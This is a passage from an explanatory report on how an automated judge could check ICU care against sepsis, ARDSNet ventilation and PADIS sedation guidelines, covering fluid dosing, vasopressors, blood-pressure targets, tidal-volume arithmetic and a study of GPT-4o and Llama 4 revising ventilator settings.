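| Possible sepsis without shock | First suspicion | Investigate, then give antibiotics if concern persists | Within 3 hours | Concern about infection has passed |
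| Septic shock, or poor organ blood flow due to sepsis | Not stated | Give crystalloid | At least 30 mL/kg in the first 3 hours | Patient's characteristics and context |
| Septic shock needing a vasopressor | First vasopressor | Choose norepinephrine | Not applicable | Cardiac dysfunction, where epinephrine is an equal choice |
| Septic shock on rising doses of norepinephrine | Not stated | Add vasopressin | No dose stated | Vasopressin unavailable |
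| Septic shock, all adults | Not stated | Adjust vasopressors to a MAP target | 65 mm Hg, give or take about 5 | Not stated |
| Septic shock, age 65 or over | Not stated | Adjust vasopressors to a MAP target | 60–65 mm Hg | Not stated |

These checks can't all use the same time limit. *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle*, a 2026 review, contrasts the panel's separate timings for each intervention with an older bundle that placed them all within one hour.

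### Antibiotics

The antibiotic check is fairly simple for the 70 kg patient with pneumonia and a MAP of 55. The clinician suspects septic shock, so the one-hour advice applies whether sepsis is possible, probable or definite. The judge needs the times of recognition and first dose.

The timing is much harder to check if the same patient has a normal blood pressure and gets antibiotics after 100 minutes. The dose was late if sepsis was probable, but on time if sepsis was only possible. If infection was unlikely, the panel suggests holding off and watching the patient, so the clinician arguably should not have given the dose yet.

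Prescott and colleagues call sepsis probable when it is the most likely diagnosis and possible when another diagnosis is also likely. The category depends on what the clinician believed at the time, which clinicians are unlikely to have written in the chart in these terms. They may also have been wrong. Kathryn Pendleton, who directs a medical ICU, says in CHEST Physician's *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation, antibiotic stewardship* that "there are times we are going to guess wrong". About 10–30% of patients who start treatment for sepsis turn out to have a non-infectious or non-bacterial condition.

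A judge that has read the whole stay can easily get this label wrong. A blood culture that grew bacteria on day two makes sepsis look definite, although in the first hour it may have been only one of several plausible explanations. The judge would then apply the one-hour limit to a clinician who had three hours. It should therefore assign the label before it sees any of the record from after the decision.

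The advice to give antibiotics within one hour is a strong recommendation based on very low-certainty evidence, both for shock and for probable sepsis without shock. The panel combined 44 observational studies with two randomised trials. Patients who got antibiotics earlier died less often, but the confidence intervals were wide and consistent with no difference. The two trials found no link between earlier treatment and survival, though most of their patients were not in shock and the gap between early and late treatment was well under three hours.

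The association was strongest and most consistent in septic shock, so GRADE's exception for life-threatening conditions fits shock better than probable sepsis with normal blood pressure. A first dose at 75 minutes misses the target in both, but the case for calling it harmful is much weaker without shock. The word "ideally" makes 60 minutes a goal, so a judge that treats minute 61 as a violation is stricter than the panel.

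### The first 30 mL/kg of fluid

The fluid recommendation covers septic shock and "sepsis-induced hypoperfusion", in which too little blood reaches the organs. Its signs are low blood pressure and raised lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are under stress. The usual trigger for fluid has been a lactate of 4 mmol/L. The panel now asks clinicians to consider fluid between 2 and 4 as well, so the recommendation is less definite for patients in that range.

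The recommendation sets a three-hour period but doesn't define when it begins. A retrospective study that the panel cites counted from the onset of sepsis. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026), in *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock*, describe the Surviving Sepsis period as starting from recognition of low blood pressure, but their own trial protocol counted from arrival in the emergency department. If the period starts at arrival, a patient whose blood pressure falls four hours later would already have failed the check.

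A judge also has to decide which fluids count. Peake and colleagues included boluses given in the ambulance and left out maintenance fluids and the liquid used to dilute drugs. If a paramedic had given the 70 kg patient 500 mL on the way to hospital, the total would be 1.5 litres instead of 1 litre.

The choice of body weight can change the answer even more. Adjusted weight is ideal weight plus 40% of the difference between actual and ideal weight. A patient with a body mass index above 30 who weighs 100 kg and has an ideal weight of 60 kg therefore has an adjusted weight of 76 kg.

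| Weight used | Calculation | Fluid at 30 mL/kg |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 100 kg | 3,000 mL |
| Ideal | 60 kg | 1,800 mL |
| Adjusted | 60 + 0.4 × (100 − 60) = 76 kg | 2,280 mL |

The panel accepts either ideal or adjusted weight for this patient. Two litres would be enough by ideal weight and 280 mL short by adjusted weight. A judge that multiplied the charted weight by 30 mL/kg would report a one-litre shortfall.

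The guideline's footnote has a misprint in the formula that matters to anyone coding this rule. It subtracts adjusted weight from actual weight, where it should subtract ideal weight. Solved as printed, the formula gives 71.4 kg and about 2,140 mL. The volumes in the guideline's table fit the correct formula better. Oddly, the table's volume for a person 1.5 m tall falls from 2.1 litres at 70 kg to 1.9 litres at 80 kg, because the table switches from actual to adjusted weight in between.

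### Does less than 30 mL/kg harm patients?

In June 2026 Peake and colleagues published ARISE FLUIDS, which is close to the trial of starting fluid volumes that the panel had lacked. It ran in 51 hospitals in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, and tested almost exactly what the clinician did for the 70 kg patient.

The patients had suspected infection, a lactate above 2 mmol/L and low blood pressure despite at least one litre of fluid. Half were assigned to stop resuscitation fluid and start a vasopressor at once, with 250 mL fluid boluses if needed. The other half were assigned to get more fluid first and a vasopressor later. Both groups had already received a median of 18 mL/kg of fluid. Over the next six hours, the vasopressor group received a median of 7 mL/kg more and the fluids group received 20 mL/kg more, so the typical totals were very roughly 25 and 38 mL/kg.

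| Outcome (963 patients) | Early vasopressor, less fluid | More fluid, later vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Median days alive and out of hospital by day 90 | 76 | 76 |
| Deaths by day 90 | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Fluid on the lungs (pulmonary oedema) | 0.6% | 5.0% |

Peter Jones, who led the study in New Zealand, concludes that clinicians can use either approach depending on the patient (Medical Research Institute of New Zealand, *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors*). That seems reasonable, but the trial was too small to show that the two are equally safe. The relative risk of death by day 90 was 1.14 with less fluid (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.54), so a meaningful increase in deaths remains possible. Staff also knew which treatment each patient was getting, and Peake and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the reports of pulmonary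 oedema.

For the 70 kg patient, one litre is 14 mL/kg, which departs from the conditional recommendation on volume. The clinician did follow another conditional recommendation, to start with a fluid bolus and add a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low. A judge could fairly report both findings, but it would need other evidence in the record, such as poor urine output that nobody acted on, before calling the litre harmful.

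### Heart failure and kidney failure

ARISE FLUIDS provides little evidence about the patients clinicians worry about most, because it excluded people who had to restrict fluid for existing conditions such as heart failure. For the initial volume in heart failure and end-stage kidney disease, the panel has only the retrospective analysis that linked not reaching 30 mL/kg to more deaths. In that analysis, as in the study of 612 hospitals, how ill the patients looked may have influenced how much fluid they got.

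Some trial evidence supports the panel's view that harm comes mostly from much larger volumes, though not in these patients. In a Zambian trial of adults with sepsis and low blood pressure, a protocol that gave a median of 3.5 litres in six hours led to more deaths in hospital than usual care with 2 litres (48.1% against 33%). Prescott and colleagues put the protocol volume at 70 mL/kg or more and the usual-care volume at about 50 mL/kg. The trial is good evidence against giving 70 mL/kg in that setting, but neither group received close to 30 mL/kg, so it can't show that 30 mL/kg is safe for someone with heart failure.

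For these patients, it may be more useful to check whether anyone reassessed them. The panel asks for frequent reassessment while the first fluid is given. It suggests guiding later fluid with dynamic tests, such as raising the patient's legs to see whether the heart pumps out more blood. In six trials, fluid guided by such tests reduced the need for dialysis (relative risk 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.98). The effect on deaths was less certain, with a pooled relative risk of 0.91 (0.79 to 1.06) from 18 mostly small trials. A chart that shows 15 mL/kg of fluid, a leg-raise test with no response and then a vasopressor records a better-reasoned decision than one that shows 30 mL/kg and no reassessment.

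### Vasopressors

Whether the clinician started with norepinephrine is the easiest of these to check, because the medication record shows which drug came first. How serious a departure is depends on the drug chosen instead. Choosing dopamine goes against a strong recommendation with high-certainty evidence, while choosing epinephrine goes against a strong recommendation with low-certainty evidence. Starting with vasopressin departs only from a conditional recommendation. If the heart is also pumping poorly, norepinephrine and epinephrine are equal choices, so the judge has to look for an echocardiogram or a similar finding before counting epinephrine as a departure.

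Some common treatment choices cannot be checked against the guideline. About a third of the ARISE FLUIDS patients with data on metaraminol use received it, but neither of the panel's recommendations on the first vasopressor mentions the drug.

Adding vasopressin is harder to check because "escalating doses" has no numerical threshold. Nine trials with 1,439 patients support adding it, with a relative risk of death of 0.89 (0.79 to 1.01), but they don't establish when. In an "in our practice" note, panelists who use vasopressin report adding it at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.3 micrograms per kg per minute (interquartile range 0.2 to 0.5). In OPTPRESS, a Japanese trial of blood-pressure targets, vasopressin was added at 0.1, according to *High blood pressure-targeted management associated with reduced benefits*, a later analysis of the trial's data.

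A patient on 0.15 and rising would therefore already be on vasopressin under the trial protocol, while most of these panelists would not yet have started it. A judge that flags the missing vasopressin at that dose applies a threshold the panel never set. The objection is much stronger if the dose is 0.6 and rising and the patient is not on vasopressin, with no reason given.

### Blood pressure

The panel strongly recommends an initial MAP target of 65 mm Hg over higher targets. In a remark, it allows a range of about 5 mm Hg around that target because MAP can't be held at exactly 65. For patients aged 65 or over, it conditionally recommends 60–65 mm Hg. A 70-year-old with a MAP of 68 is therefore within the range for all adults but above the range for older ones.

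The guideline also sets no deadline for reaching the target, as *Is arterial hypotension the real enemy in septic shock* (Wieruszewski and Jozwiak, 2026) points out. A judge can report that the pressure stayed below 60 for two hours, but has to decide for itself whether that was too long.

Cuff measurements of blood pressure are also less exact than the target. Across 12 studies that the panel reviewed, mean pressure from a cuff was within 10 mm Hg of the arterial catheter reading only 73% of the time, so a single cuff reading of 58 is poor evidence that a patient was outside a range only 10 mm Hg wide.

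Three trials provide most of the evidence on the target itself.

| Trial | Patients | Targets (mm Hg) | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEPSISPAM | Adults with septic shock | 65–70 or 80–85 | No difference |
| 65 trial | 2,463 analysed, aged 65 or over, with low pressure from widened vessels | 60–65 or usual care | 41.0% or 43.8% at 90 days |
| OPTPRESS | 518 with septic shock, aged 65 or over | 65–70 or 80–85 | More with the higher target |

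The difference in 90-day mortality in the 65 trial was not statistically significant. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Effect of Reduced Exposure to Vasopressors on 90-Day Mortality* quotes an editorial that calls the result indeterminate. When the panel pooled the data on patients aged 65 or over, a lower blood pressure target reduced deaths (relative risk 0.89, 0.81 to 0.98). The panel rates that estimate as high certainty but grades the recommendation itself as low.

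Patients assigned to a MAP target of 60–65 mm Hg in the 65 trial averaged 67, and those in usual care averaged 73. A judge that marks down a 70-year-old's MAP of 67 would be penalizing the average pressure in the group whose results support the lower target.

Chronic hypertension is the obvious reason to aim for a higher blood pressure, since organs used to high pressure might need it. In SEPSISPAM, the trial that *Heterogeneity in the response to a high vs low mean arterial pressure* (2025) re-examines, the share of patients with chronic hypertension who needed dialysis was 10.5 percentage points lower with the higher target. But this was a subgroup result, the higher target caused more atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) across the trial, and average pressures in both treatment groups were above their target ranges.

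OPTPRESS tested a higher blood pressure target in older people with septic shock. *Optimal target blood pressure in elderly with septic shock (OPTPRESS) trial*, the study protocol, explains that the trial used age as a stand-in for hypertension because emergency staff often don't know a patient's normal blood pressure. The investigators expected the higher target to help. But they stopped the trial early because more patients in the higher-target group were dying, according to UMEM Educational Pearls, a University of Maryland teaching site.

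A mean arterial pressure target of 80 mm Hg for a 72-year-old is therefore hard to justify by hypertension alone. For a 50-year-old with long-standing hypertension and failing kidneys, the same target still departs from a strong recommendation, but the clinician could defend it with the SEPSISPAM subgroup result. The guideline makes no exception for either patient, so a judge that checks only the target would treat them alike.

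ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 compared usual care with a personalised protocol that adjusts treatment to capillary refill time, in 1,467 patients with septic shock. Capillary refill time is how long colour takes to return to the skin after someone presses on it, and the usual goal is three seconds or less. The trial's main outcome was a win ratio, which compares patients across the two groups first on survival, then on time on organ support, then on length of hospital stay. The protocol group had 1.16 wins for every loss (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.33). This combined score does not show on its own that the protocol saved lives.

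The trial came out after the panel had finalised its recommendations, which already included a conditional recommendation to use capillary refill time alongside other measures. Refill time doesn't always move with MAP or lactate, so a judge can learn something from it that MAP doesn't show. A 55-year-old with a MAP of 59, warm skin and a refill time of two seconds is in a different position from one with the same MAP and a refill time of six seconds. A judge can distinguish these patients only if someone at the bedside recorded the refill time.

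## What can be checked against the ARDSNet ventilation protocol?

ARDSNet began as a trial protocol, so it gives a judge more numbers to check than the sepsis guideline does. Most of the checks are simple arithmetic on the size of a breath, using a body weight calculated from height. A judge that uses the weight in the chart instead can get the answer badly wrong.

### The trial of 2000

The tidal volume is the volume of gas a ventilator delivers with each breath. In ARDS, parts of the lung collapse or fill with fluid, so each breath goes into the parts that are still open and can overstretch them. Wiedemann and Arroliga (2000), two of the trial's investigators, explain in *Acute respiratory distress syndrome* that clinicians in the 1990s commonly gave 10 to 15 mL per kg of body weight, although people at rest breathe only 6 to 7.

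*Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000) reported the main results of a trial that recruited patients at ten US hospitals between March 1996 and March 1999. The patients had ARDS or a milder form then called acute lung injury. The investigators randomly assigned half to start at a tidal volume of 6 mL/kg and half at 12 mL/kg. They also limited the plateau pressure, the airway pressure during a half-second pause after the ventilator delivers a breath, to 30 cm H2O in the 6 mL/kg group and 50 in the 12 mL/kg group.

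| | 6 mL/kg group | 12 mL/kg group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 432 | 429 |
| Mean tidal volume, days 1–3 (mL/kg) | 6.2 | 11.8 |
| Mean plateau pressure, days 1–3 (cm H2O) | 25 | 33 |
| Died before going home breathing unaided | 31.0% | 39.8% |
| Breathing unaided by day 28 | 65.7% | 55.0% |

The investigators planned to enrol 1,000 patients but stopped at 861 because fewer patients were dying in the group given smaller breaths. The difference in mortality was 8.8 percentage points, or roughly one death avoided for every 11 patients treated.

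This is strong evidence against 12 mL/kg but much weaker evidence about 7 or 8. *Is the Current Management of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Really Evidence Based?* makes this objection and adds that 12 was somewhat higher than the volumes clinicians usually chose. Three smaller trials from 1998 and 1999 had found no survival benefit from protective volumes averaging 7 to 8 mL/kg. Wiedemann and Arroliga reply that those trials had only 52 to 120 patients each and let more carbon dioxide build up in the blood.

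Observational studies disagree about intermediate tidal volumes. The review *Challenges in ARDS Definition, Management, and Identification of Effective Personalized Therapies* cites a study of 482 patients with ARDS in which each extra 1 mL/kg above 6.5 mL/kg was associated with 23% higher ICU mortality. But *Temporal changes in the epidemiology, management, and outcome from acute respiratory distress syndrome*, which compared two large European cohorts, found no independent link between death and a first-day volume above 8 mL/kg. A judge therefore has much stronger grounds for calling 12 mL/kg harmful than for calling 7.5 mL/kg harmful.

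### The protocol as an algorithm

ARDSNet's *Mechanical Ventilation Protocol Summary* (2008) condenses the method to a short card. It covers patients who suddenly develop poor oxygenation and shadows across both lungs on imaging, with no clinical sign that back pressure from the heart is the cause. Oxygenation is measured by the PaO2/FiO2 ratio, which is the oxygen pressure in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled gas. The ratio must be no higher than 300, so a patient with a PaO2 of 80 mm Hg on 50% oxygen, whose ratio is 160, meets this criterion.

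The clinician first calculates the predicted body weight (PBW), in kg:

Men: PBW = 50 + 0.91 × (height in cm − 152.4)

Women: PBW = 45.5 + 0.91 × (height in cm − 152.4)

Lung size follows height and sex fairly closely, while fat and retained fluid add weight without enlarging the lungs. The patients in the trial weighed about 20% more than their predicted weight.

The remaining steps are:

1. Start at 8 mL/kg PBW in any ventilator mode. Reduce the volume by 1 mL/kg at least every two hours until it reaches 6.
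2. Set the breathing rate to keep the total ventilation per minute about the same, up to 35 breaths a minute.
3. Measure the plateau pressure at least every four hours, and after each change in tidal volume or PEEP (the pressure the ventilator keeps in the lungs between breaths). If it exceeds 30 cm H2O, reduce the volume by 1 mL/kg at a time, to no less than 4. If it is under 25 and the volume is under 6, increase the volume.
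4. Keep arterial pH between 7.30 and 7.45. If it is between 7.15 and 7.30, raise the breathing rate. If it is below 7.15, raise the rate to 35, and if that fails, increase the volume by 1 mL/kg at a time.
5. Keep PaO2 between 55 and 80 mm Hg, or oxygen saturation between 88% and 95%, with a PEEP of at least 5 cm H2O.

The protocol allows larger breaths in two cases. A patient who struggles against the ventilator, or starts a new breath before finishing the last, can receive 7 or 8 mL/kg if the plateau pressure stays below 30. If the patient has the severe acidosis described in step 4, clinicians can increase the volume even if the plateau pressure then exceeds 30.

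The 2008 card starts at 8 mL/kg, whereas the low-volume patients in the original trial started at 6. A setting of 8 mL/kg in the first hour therefore complies with the card but not with the trial's protocol. RealICU's Oracle gets only the name "ARDSNet" and could apply either version.

The card also has two tables that pair PEEP with the fraction of inhaled oxygen. Some of the pairings are:

| Oxygen fraction | PEEP in the lower table (cm H2O) | PEEP in the higher table (cm H2O) |
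|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 | 5–14 |
| 0.4 | 5–8 | 14–16 |
| 0.5 | 8–10 | 16–20 |
| 0.7 | 10–14 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 14–18 | 22 |
| 1.0 | 18–24 | 22–24 |

ARDSNet marks these combinations "not required", so a judge shouldn't flag a PEEP just because it matches neither table. OpenAnesthesia's *Lung protection ventilation pressure goal* reports that a 2004 trial of the two approaches, with average PEEPs of 8.3 and 13.2 cm H2O, found similar outcomes. After the first 171 patients, the investigators dropped every pairing with a PEEP below 12 from the higher table, according to Critical Care Reviews, but the 2008 card still includes those pairings.

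The last part of the card covers weaning. Staff should test daily whether the patient can breathe without much help, provided the patient meets conditions such as low oxygen needs, a systolic blood pressure of at least 90 mm Hg without vasopressors, and no muscle relaxants. A judge can check whether staff did the test. One condition is that the patient has been "in the study for at least 12 hours", so a judge following the card literally would never find a patient outside a trial eligible.

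### One patient and three weights

A woman with ARDS might be 160 cm tall, weigh 90 kg and receive breaths of 450 mL. Her predicted body weight is 45.5 + 0.91 × (160 − 152.4), or 52.4 kg.

| Weight used | kg | 450 mL per kg | Volume at 6 mL/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 52.4 | 8.6 mL/kg | 314 mL |
| Adjusted | 67.4 | 6.7 mL/kg | 405 mL |
| Actual | 90 | 5.0 mL/kg | 540 mL |

Only the first row is correct. A judge that divides by actual weight would rate the breaths as small and pass them. If it then recommended 6 mL/kg of actual weight, it would propose 540 mL, which is 10.3 mL/kg of predicted weight and not far from the volume that did worse in the trial.

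Using the adjusted weight is an easier mistake to miss. The woman's body mass index is 35, so the sepsis panel would accept her adjusted weight for calculating fluid. A judge that had just checked her fluid might reuse that weight for her tidal volume, get 6.7 mL/kg and flag no error.

Under the 2008 card, her tidal volume should start at 419 mL or less, be at 367 mL within two hours and reach 314 mL within four. Breath stacking would justify up to 419 mL. Only severe acidosis could justify 450 mL, so the judge needs her latest blood gas and breathing rate before it flags the volume.

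A safe correction also has to raise the breathing rate. At 18 breaths a minute, 450 mL gives 8.1 litres of ventilation per minute. At 314 mL, she would need about 26 breaths a minute to get the same amount. Otherwise, her carbon dioxide would rise and her pH would fall. Clinicians in the trial made the same adjustment, and the rate averaged about 28 breaths a minute in the low-volume group and 18 in the other. If an AI agent proposes the right volume but leaves the rate at 18, a judge should not mark the proposal as fully correct.

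### What the record has to contain

Small errors in height can change the verdict. If someone had estimated this woman's height as 165 cm, her predicted weight would be 57.0 kg and the same breath would come to 7.9 mL/kg. Recording her as male would have almost the same effect. Either mistake would make a breath that breaches an 8 mL/kg limit appear to meet it, so a judge should report which height it used and treat results close to a limit with caution.

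A charted tidal volume is only a sample, so one reading of 450 mL is weak evidence of the volumes delivered over a whole afternoon. Moin, Bennett and colleagues compared charted values with continuous ventilator recordings in *Waveform data capture substantial variation in tidal volume and other respiratory parameters*. The correlation was only 0.454 in patients on mandatory modes, where one would expect the ventilator to deliver much the same breath every time.

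Plateau pressure is harder to get because someone has to pause the ventilator to measure it. Peak pressure, which the ventilator shows with every breath, can't replace it because it also includes the pressure needed to push gas through the tubing and airways. If the record has no plateau pressure for four hours, a judge can report a departure from the ARDSNet schedule but can't determine whether the pressure was safe.

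The diagnosis is often missing too. *Epidemiology, Patterns of Care, and Mortality for Patients With Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* (Bellani, Laffey and colleagues, 2016) reports the LUNG SAFE study of ICUs in 50 countries. Clinicians recognised ARDS in only 60% of cases, and fewer than two thirds of the 3,022 patients with ARDS received tidal volumes of 8 mL/kg or less. *Validation of a tool for estimating clinician recognition of ARDS* (2023) puts the use of low-volume ventilation even lower, at possibly just 19%. The 2026 sepsis guideline still warns that clinicians often miss ARDS or diagnose it late.

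A judge that applies the protocol only when the word "ARDS" appears in the chart would therefore skip many of the patients the protocol was meant for. It can instead apply the entry criteria itself, using blood gases and imaging reports. If the patient has no arterial sample, SCCM allows pulse oximeter saturation in place of PaO2, but warns that this is less accurate in shock, in patients with darker skin, and at saturations below 90% or above 97%.

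If a patient met the criteria for ARDS and nobody noticed, the judge should report the missed diagnosis as well as the large breaths, because the two problems have different remedies. As with sepsis, the judge should decide whether the patient had ARDS before it sees the later record.

The 2023 tool uses routinely recorded hospital data, including height, sex and tidal volume, to estimate whether clinicians recognised ARDS. It is useful for studying recognition across many hospitals, but a judge can't use it to decide whether the protocol applied, because low tidal volumes would then count as evidence of ARDS, the diagnosis for which the protocol requires them.

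### A setting can pass one guideline and fail another

The American Thoracic Society (ATS) recommends tidal volumes of 4–8 mL/kg predicted body weight and a plateau pressure below 30 cm H2O in ARDS. *An Update on Management of Adult Patients with Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* (Qadir, Sahetya and colleagues, 2024) keeps this from the 2017 edition as a strong recommendation with moderate certainty. The Surviving Sepsis panel makes a strong recommendation, with high certainty, for 6 mL/kg in ARDS. For patients with sepsis and respiratory failure but no ARDS, it suggests 6–8 mL/kg rather than smaller tidal volumes.

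For the woman in the example, four possible volumes compare as follows, assuming a plateau pressure between 25 and 30, no acidosis and no breath stacking:

| Volume | ARDSNet card, after 4 hours | ATS, ARDS | Sepsis panel, ARDS | Sepsis panel, no ARDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262 mL (5 mL/kg) | Pass | Pass | Below 6 | Below range |
| 314 mL (6 mL/kg) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 393 mL (7.5 mL/kg) | Too high | Pass | Above 6 | Pass |
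| 450 mL (8.6 mL/kg) | Too high | Too high | Above 6 | Above range |

The sepsis column for ARDS does not use the word "fail" because the panel compared 6 mL/kg with volumes above 10 mL/kg. Both 7.5 and 8.6 mL/kg lie between the volume the panel recommends and the volumes it recommends against. A judge that calls 7.5 mL/kg a violation of a strong, high-certainty recommendation overstates what the panel concluded.

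The ATS range is the better basis for a firm verdict because it has an upper limit. Qadir and colleagues also state that adherence to a strong recommendation can serve as a quality measure. But in the 2017 edition, Fan, Del Sorbo, Goligher and colleagues cautioned against treating any of the recommendations as mandatory and limited them to patients with ARDS.

The French guideline *Formal guidelines* recommends about 6 mL/kg in recognised ARDS unless the patient has severe metabolic acidosis. Its experts suggest a similar approach for every sedated patient on a ventilator, because clinicians often fail to recognise ARDS. A patient without known ARDS on 7.5 mL/kg would be within the sepsis panel's range but above the French one. The advice for all sedated patients is only expert opinion, but it makes the check depend less on whether clinicians have diagnosed ARDS.

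The oxygen targets also conflict. A saturation of 97% is above ARDSNet's range, but the sepsis panel accepts either a liberal or a conservative target, and most of the trials it reviewed set the liberal target at 96% or higher. A saturation of 89% meets ARDSNet's goal but is below the conservative target in those trials, which was roughly 90–93%.

The ARDSNet card omits some of the most useful treatments. ATS strongly recommends turning patients with severe ARDS face down for more than 12 hours a day, and the sepsis panel suggests it for moderate to severe cases. Care that left a patient with severe ARDS on their back all week could still pass every check on the card. The guidelines also differ over muscle relaxants.

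ATS and the sepsis panel both suggest higher PEEP in moderate to severe ARDS, so a clinician who follows ARDSNet's lower-PEEP table departs from two conditional recommendations. The sepsis panel also strongly recommends against "an incremental PEEP titration strategy", and the ARDSNet card describes its tables as "incremental FiO2/PEEP combinations". A judge that matches phrases might conclude that the panel recommends against the ARDSNet tables, but the panel probably means the stepwise increases that clinicians use to open collapsed lung, since ATS strongly recommends against prolonged manoeuvres of that kind.

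### Why one volume may not suit every lung

Predicted body weight estimates the size of a healthy lung. In ARDS the part still open to gas can be much smaller, and patients of the same height differ greatly in how much is left. Clinicians can estimate it from compliance, which is the volume the lungs and chest wall take in for each unit of pressure. Elastance is the inverse, a measure of stiffness. Dividing the breath by compliance gives the driving pressure, the rise in pressure that the breath causes:

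driving pressure = tidal volume / compliance = plateau pressure − PEEP

Suppose two women are both 160 cm tall and both have a PEEP of 10 cm H2O.

| | More compliant lungs | Stiffer lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Tidal volume | 450 mL (8.6 mL/kg) | 314 mL (6.0 mL/kg) |
| Compliance (mL per cm H2O) | 40 | 16 |
| Driving pressure (cm H2O) | 11 | 20 |
| Plateau pressure (cm H2O) | 21 | Just under 30 |

A judge using the ARDSNet card would flag the first woman and pass the second, although the second woman's driving pressure is nearly twice as high.

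There is a fair amount of evidence that the second woman is the one to worry about. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Azzam, Khattab and colleagues, 2026) reviews reanalyses covering more than 3,500 patients, in which each increase of about 7 cm H2O in driving pressure was associated with 1.4 times the mortality, even when tidal volume and plateau pressure were within the usual protective limits. In the two European cohorts, a first-day driving pressure above 14 or a plateau pressure above 29 predicted death, but a large tidal volume did not. *Interaction between low tidal volume ventilation strategy and severity of acute respiratory distress syndrome* cites a study by Terragni and colleagues in which patients with more collapsed lung were more prone to ventilator injury even at 6 mL/kg.

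The ARDSNet trial has its own figures on stiffness, from 502 of its patients.

| Lungs at the start | Deaths at 6 mL/kg | Deaths at 12 mL/kg | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiffest quarter | 32.6% | 46.9% | 14.3 points |
| Others | 27.5% | 35.3% | 7.8 points |

The benefit looks nearly twice as large in stiff lungs, as the driving-pressure argument predicts. But the stiffest quarter had only about 126 patients, too few to establish that the benefit differs. Wiedemann and Arroliga instead concluded from these numbers that patients with less stiff lungs also benefited and should get small breaths too.

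They also argued that volume may matter more than pressure. Before the trial, most investigators thought a plateau pressure under 35 was safe whatever the volume. The 12 mL/kg group's plateau pressure averaged less than that in the first days, and the group still did much worse. This is a good argument against relying on plateau pressure alone, but not against using driving pressure, because doubling the breath in similar lungs also raises the driving pressure.

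Nobody assigned the driving pressures in these analyses. Sicker lungs are stiffer, so a high driving pressure may partly be a sign of severe disease rather than the cause of death. Azzam and colleagues concede that most of the evidence for tailoring ventilation to types of patient is observational or comes from reanalyses, with little prospective testing. A judge could reasonably report a driving pressure of 20 as a concern, but neither the ATS nor the sepsis recommendations support calling it a breach.

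Breathing rate and obesity also complicate the check. Azzam and colleagues point out that a high rate can injure a small open lung even when each breath is small, because the ventilator delivers more energy per minute. ARDSNet allows up to 35 breaths a minute to compensate for small volumes. In obese patients, a heavy, stiff chest wall absorbs some of the airway pressure, so a plateau pressure of 31 might stretch the lungs of the 90 kg woman less than those of a thin patient.

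Patients may also differ in ways that ventilator measurements don't show. Researchers have used blood markers and clinical data to divide ARDS into two inflammatory subtypes. About 45–50% of hyperinflammatory patients die within 90 days, compared with about 20% of hypoinflammatory patients. In a reanalysis of the 2004 PEEP trial, known as ALVEOLI, higher PEEP appeared to help hyperinflammatory patients but gave hypoinflammatory patients no benefit and possibly some harm. The trial's similar overall outcomes may therefore reflect two opposite effects. Azzam and colleagues regard this result as a hypothesis for new trials. A judge could rarely use it anyway, because the classification relies on markers such as interleukin-6 that an ordinary chart may not include.

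### GPT-4o and Llama 4 as ventilator reviewers

Schmid and colleagues (2026) tested language models on this task in *Using Large Language Models to Align an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System*. Schmid presented the work at the ATS conference on 19 May 2026, according to the programme of the PAIR Center (2026), their research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

The group used data from 11,228 patients in their first 24 hours on a ventilator. An existing AI system had recommended a tidal volume for each patient. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick received that recommendation along with clinical data such as the current settings, breathing rate and pH. The prompt told them to bring the treatment into line with lung-protective guidelines, including a tidal volume of 6 mL/kg PBW, and to adjust the breathing rate to match.

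| Source of the settings | Median tidal volume, mL/kg (middle half of patients) | Median ventilation, litres per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 6.9 (6.1–7.6) | 9.0 |
| First AI system | 6.8 (6.1–7.5) | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o's revision | 6.0 (5.8–6.3) | 8.5 |
| Llama 4's revision | 6.0 (6.0–6.0) | 9.2 |

The prompt had told both models to use 6 mL/kg, so their move to that typical volume mostly shows that they followed an instruction. It doesn't show that they could find or interpret a guideline. The first system's volumes weren't obviously wrong either, because at least half were already inside the ATS range, and Schmid and colleagues did not limit the sample to patients with ARDS, for whom 6 mL/kg is the standard.

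Acidosis was a better test, because the right answer depends on the patient. For patients with a low pH, around 7.2, GPT-4o raised the tidal volume by a median of 0.15 mL/kg and Llama 4 by 5.3. Added to a typical starting volume of 6.8, Llama 4's increase would give roughly 12 mL/kg, the volume with the higher death rate in the ARDSNet trial. At a pH of 7.2, the ARDSNet protocol calls for raising the breathing rate and keeping the tidal volume unchanged. Even below 7.15, clinicians first raise the rate to 35 breaths per minute and then increase the volume by 1 mL/kg at a time.

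Llama 4 had apparently learned that acidosis permits larger breaths, but not the conditions under which it does. This error doesn't show in its overall median of exactly 6.0, which is a good reason to score a ventilator judge separately on the exceptions. Both models are well behind those of late 2026, so a current model might not make the same mistake. Schmid and colleagues call for more validation and an analysis of outliers. In the meantime, ordinary software could hold back any proposed volume above 8 mL/kg unless the record shows a pH below 7.15 with the rate already at 35.

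## What can be checked against the PADIS sedation guideline?

Most patients on a ventilator also need sedatives, and a judge would assess their sedation against the PADIS guideline. PADIS has fewer numbers to check than the ARDSNet card. Whether a drug or depth of sedation complies often depends on the clinician's goal, which may not be in the chart.

The main guideline dates from 2018. In February 2025, *A Focused Update to the Clinical Practice Guideline* (Lewis, Balas and Stollings, 2025) added five statements, including one on a new topic, anxiety. The rest of the 2018 guideline still applies, so a judge needs both texts.

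| Topic | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sedation on a ventilator | Propofol or dexmedetomidine rather than a benzodiazepine | Dexmedetomidine rather than propofol, if light sedation or less delirium is the priority |
| Antipsychotics for delirium | Not routinely | No recommendation |
| Mobilisation | Provide it | Provide more than usual |
| Melatonin | No recommendation | Give it |
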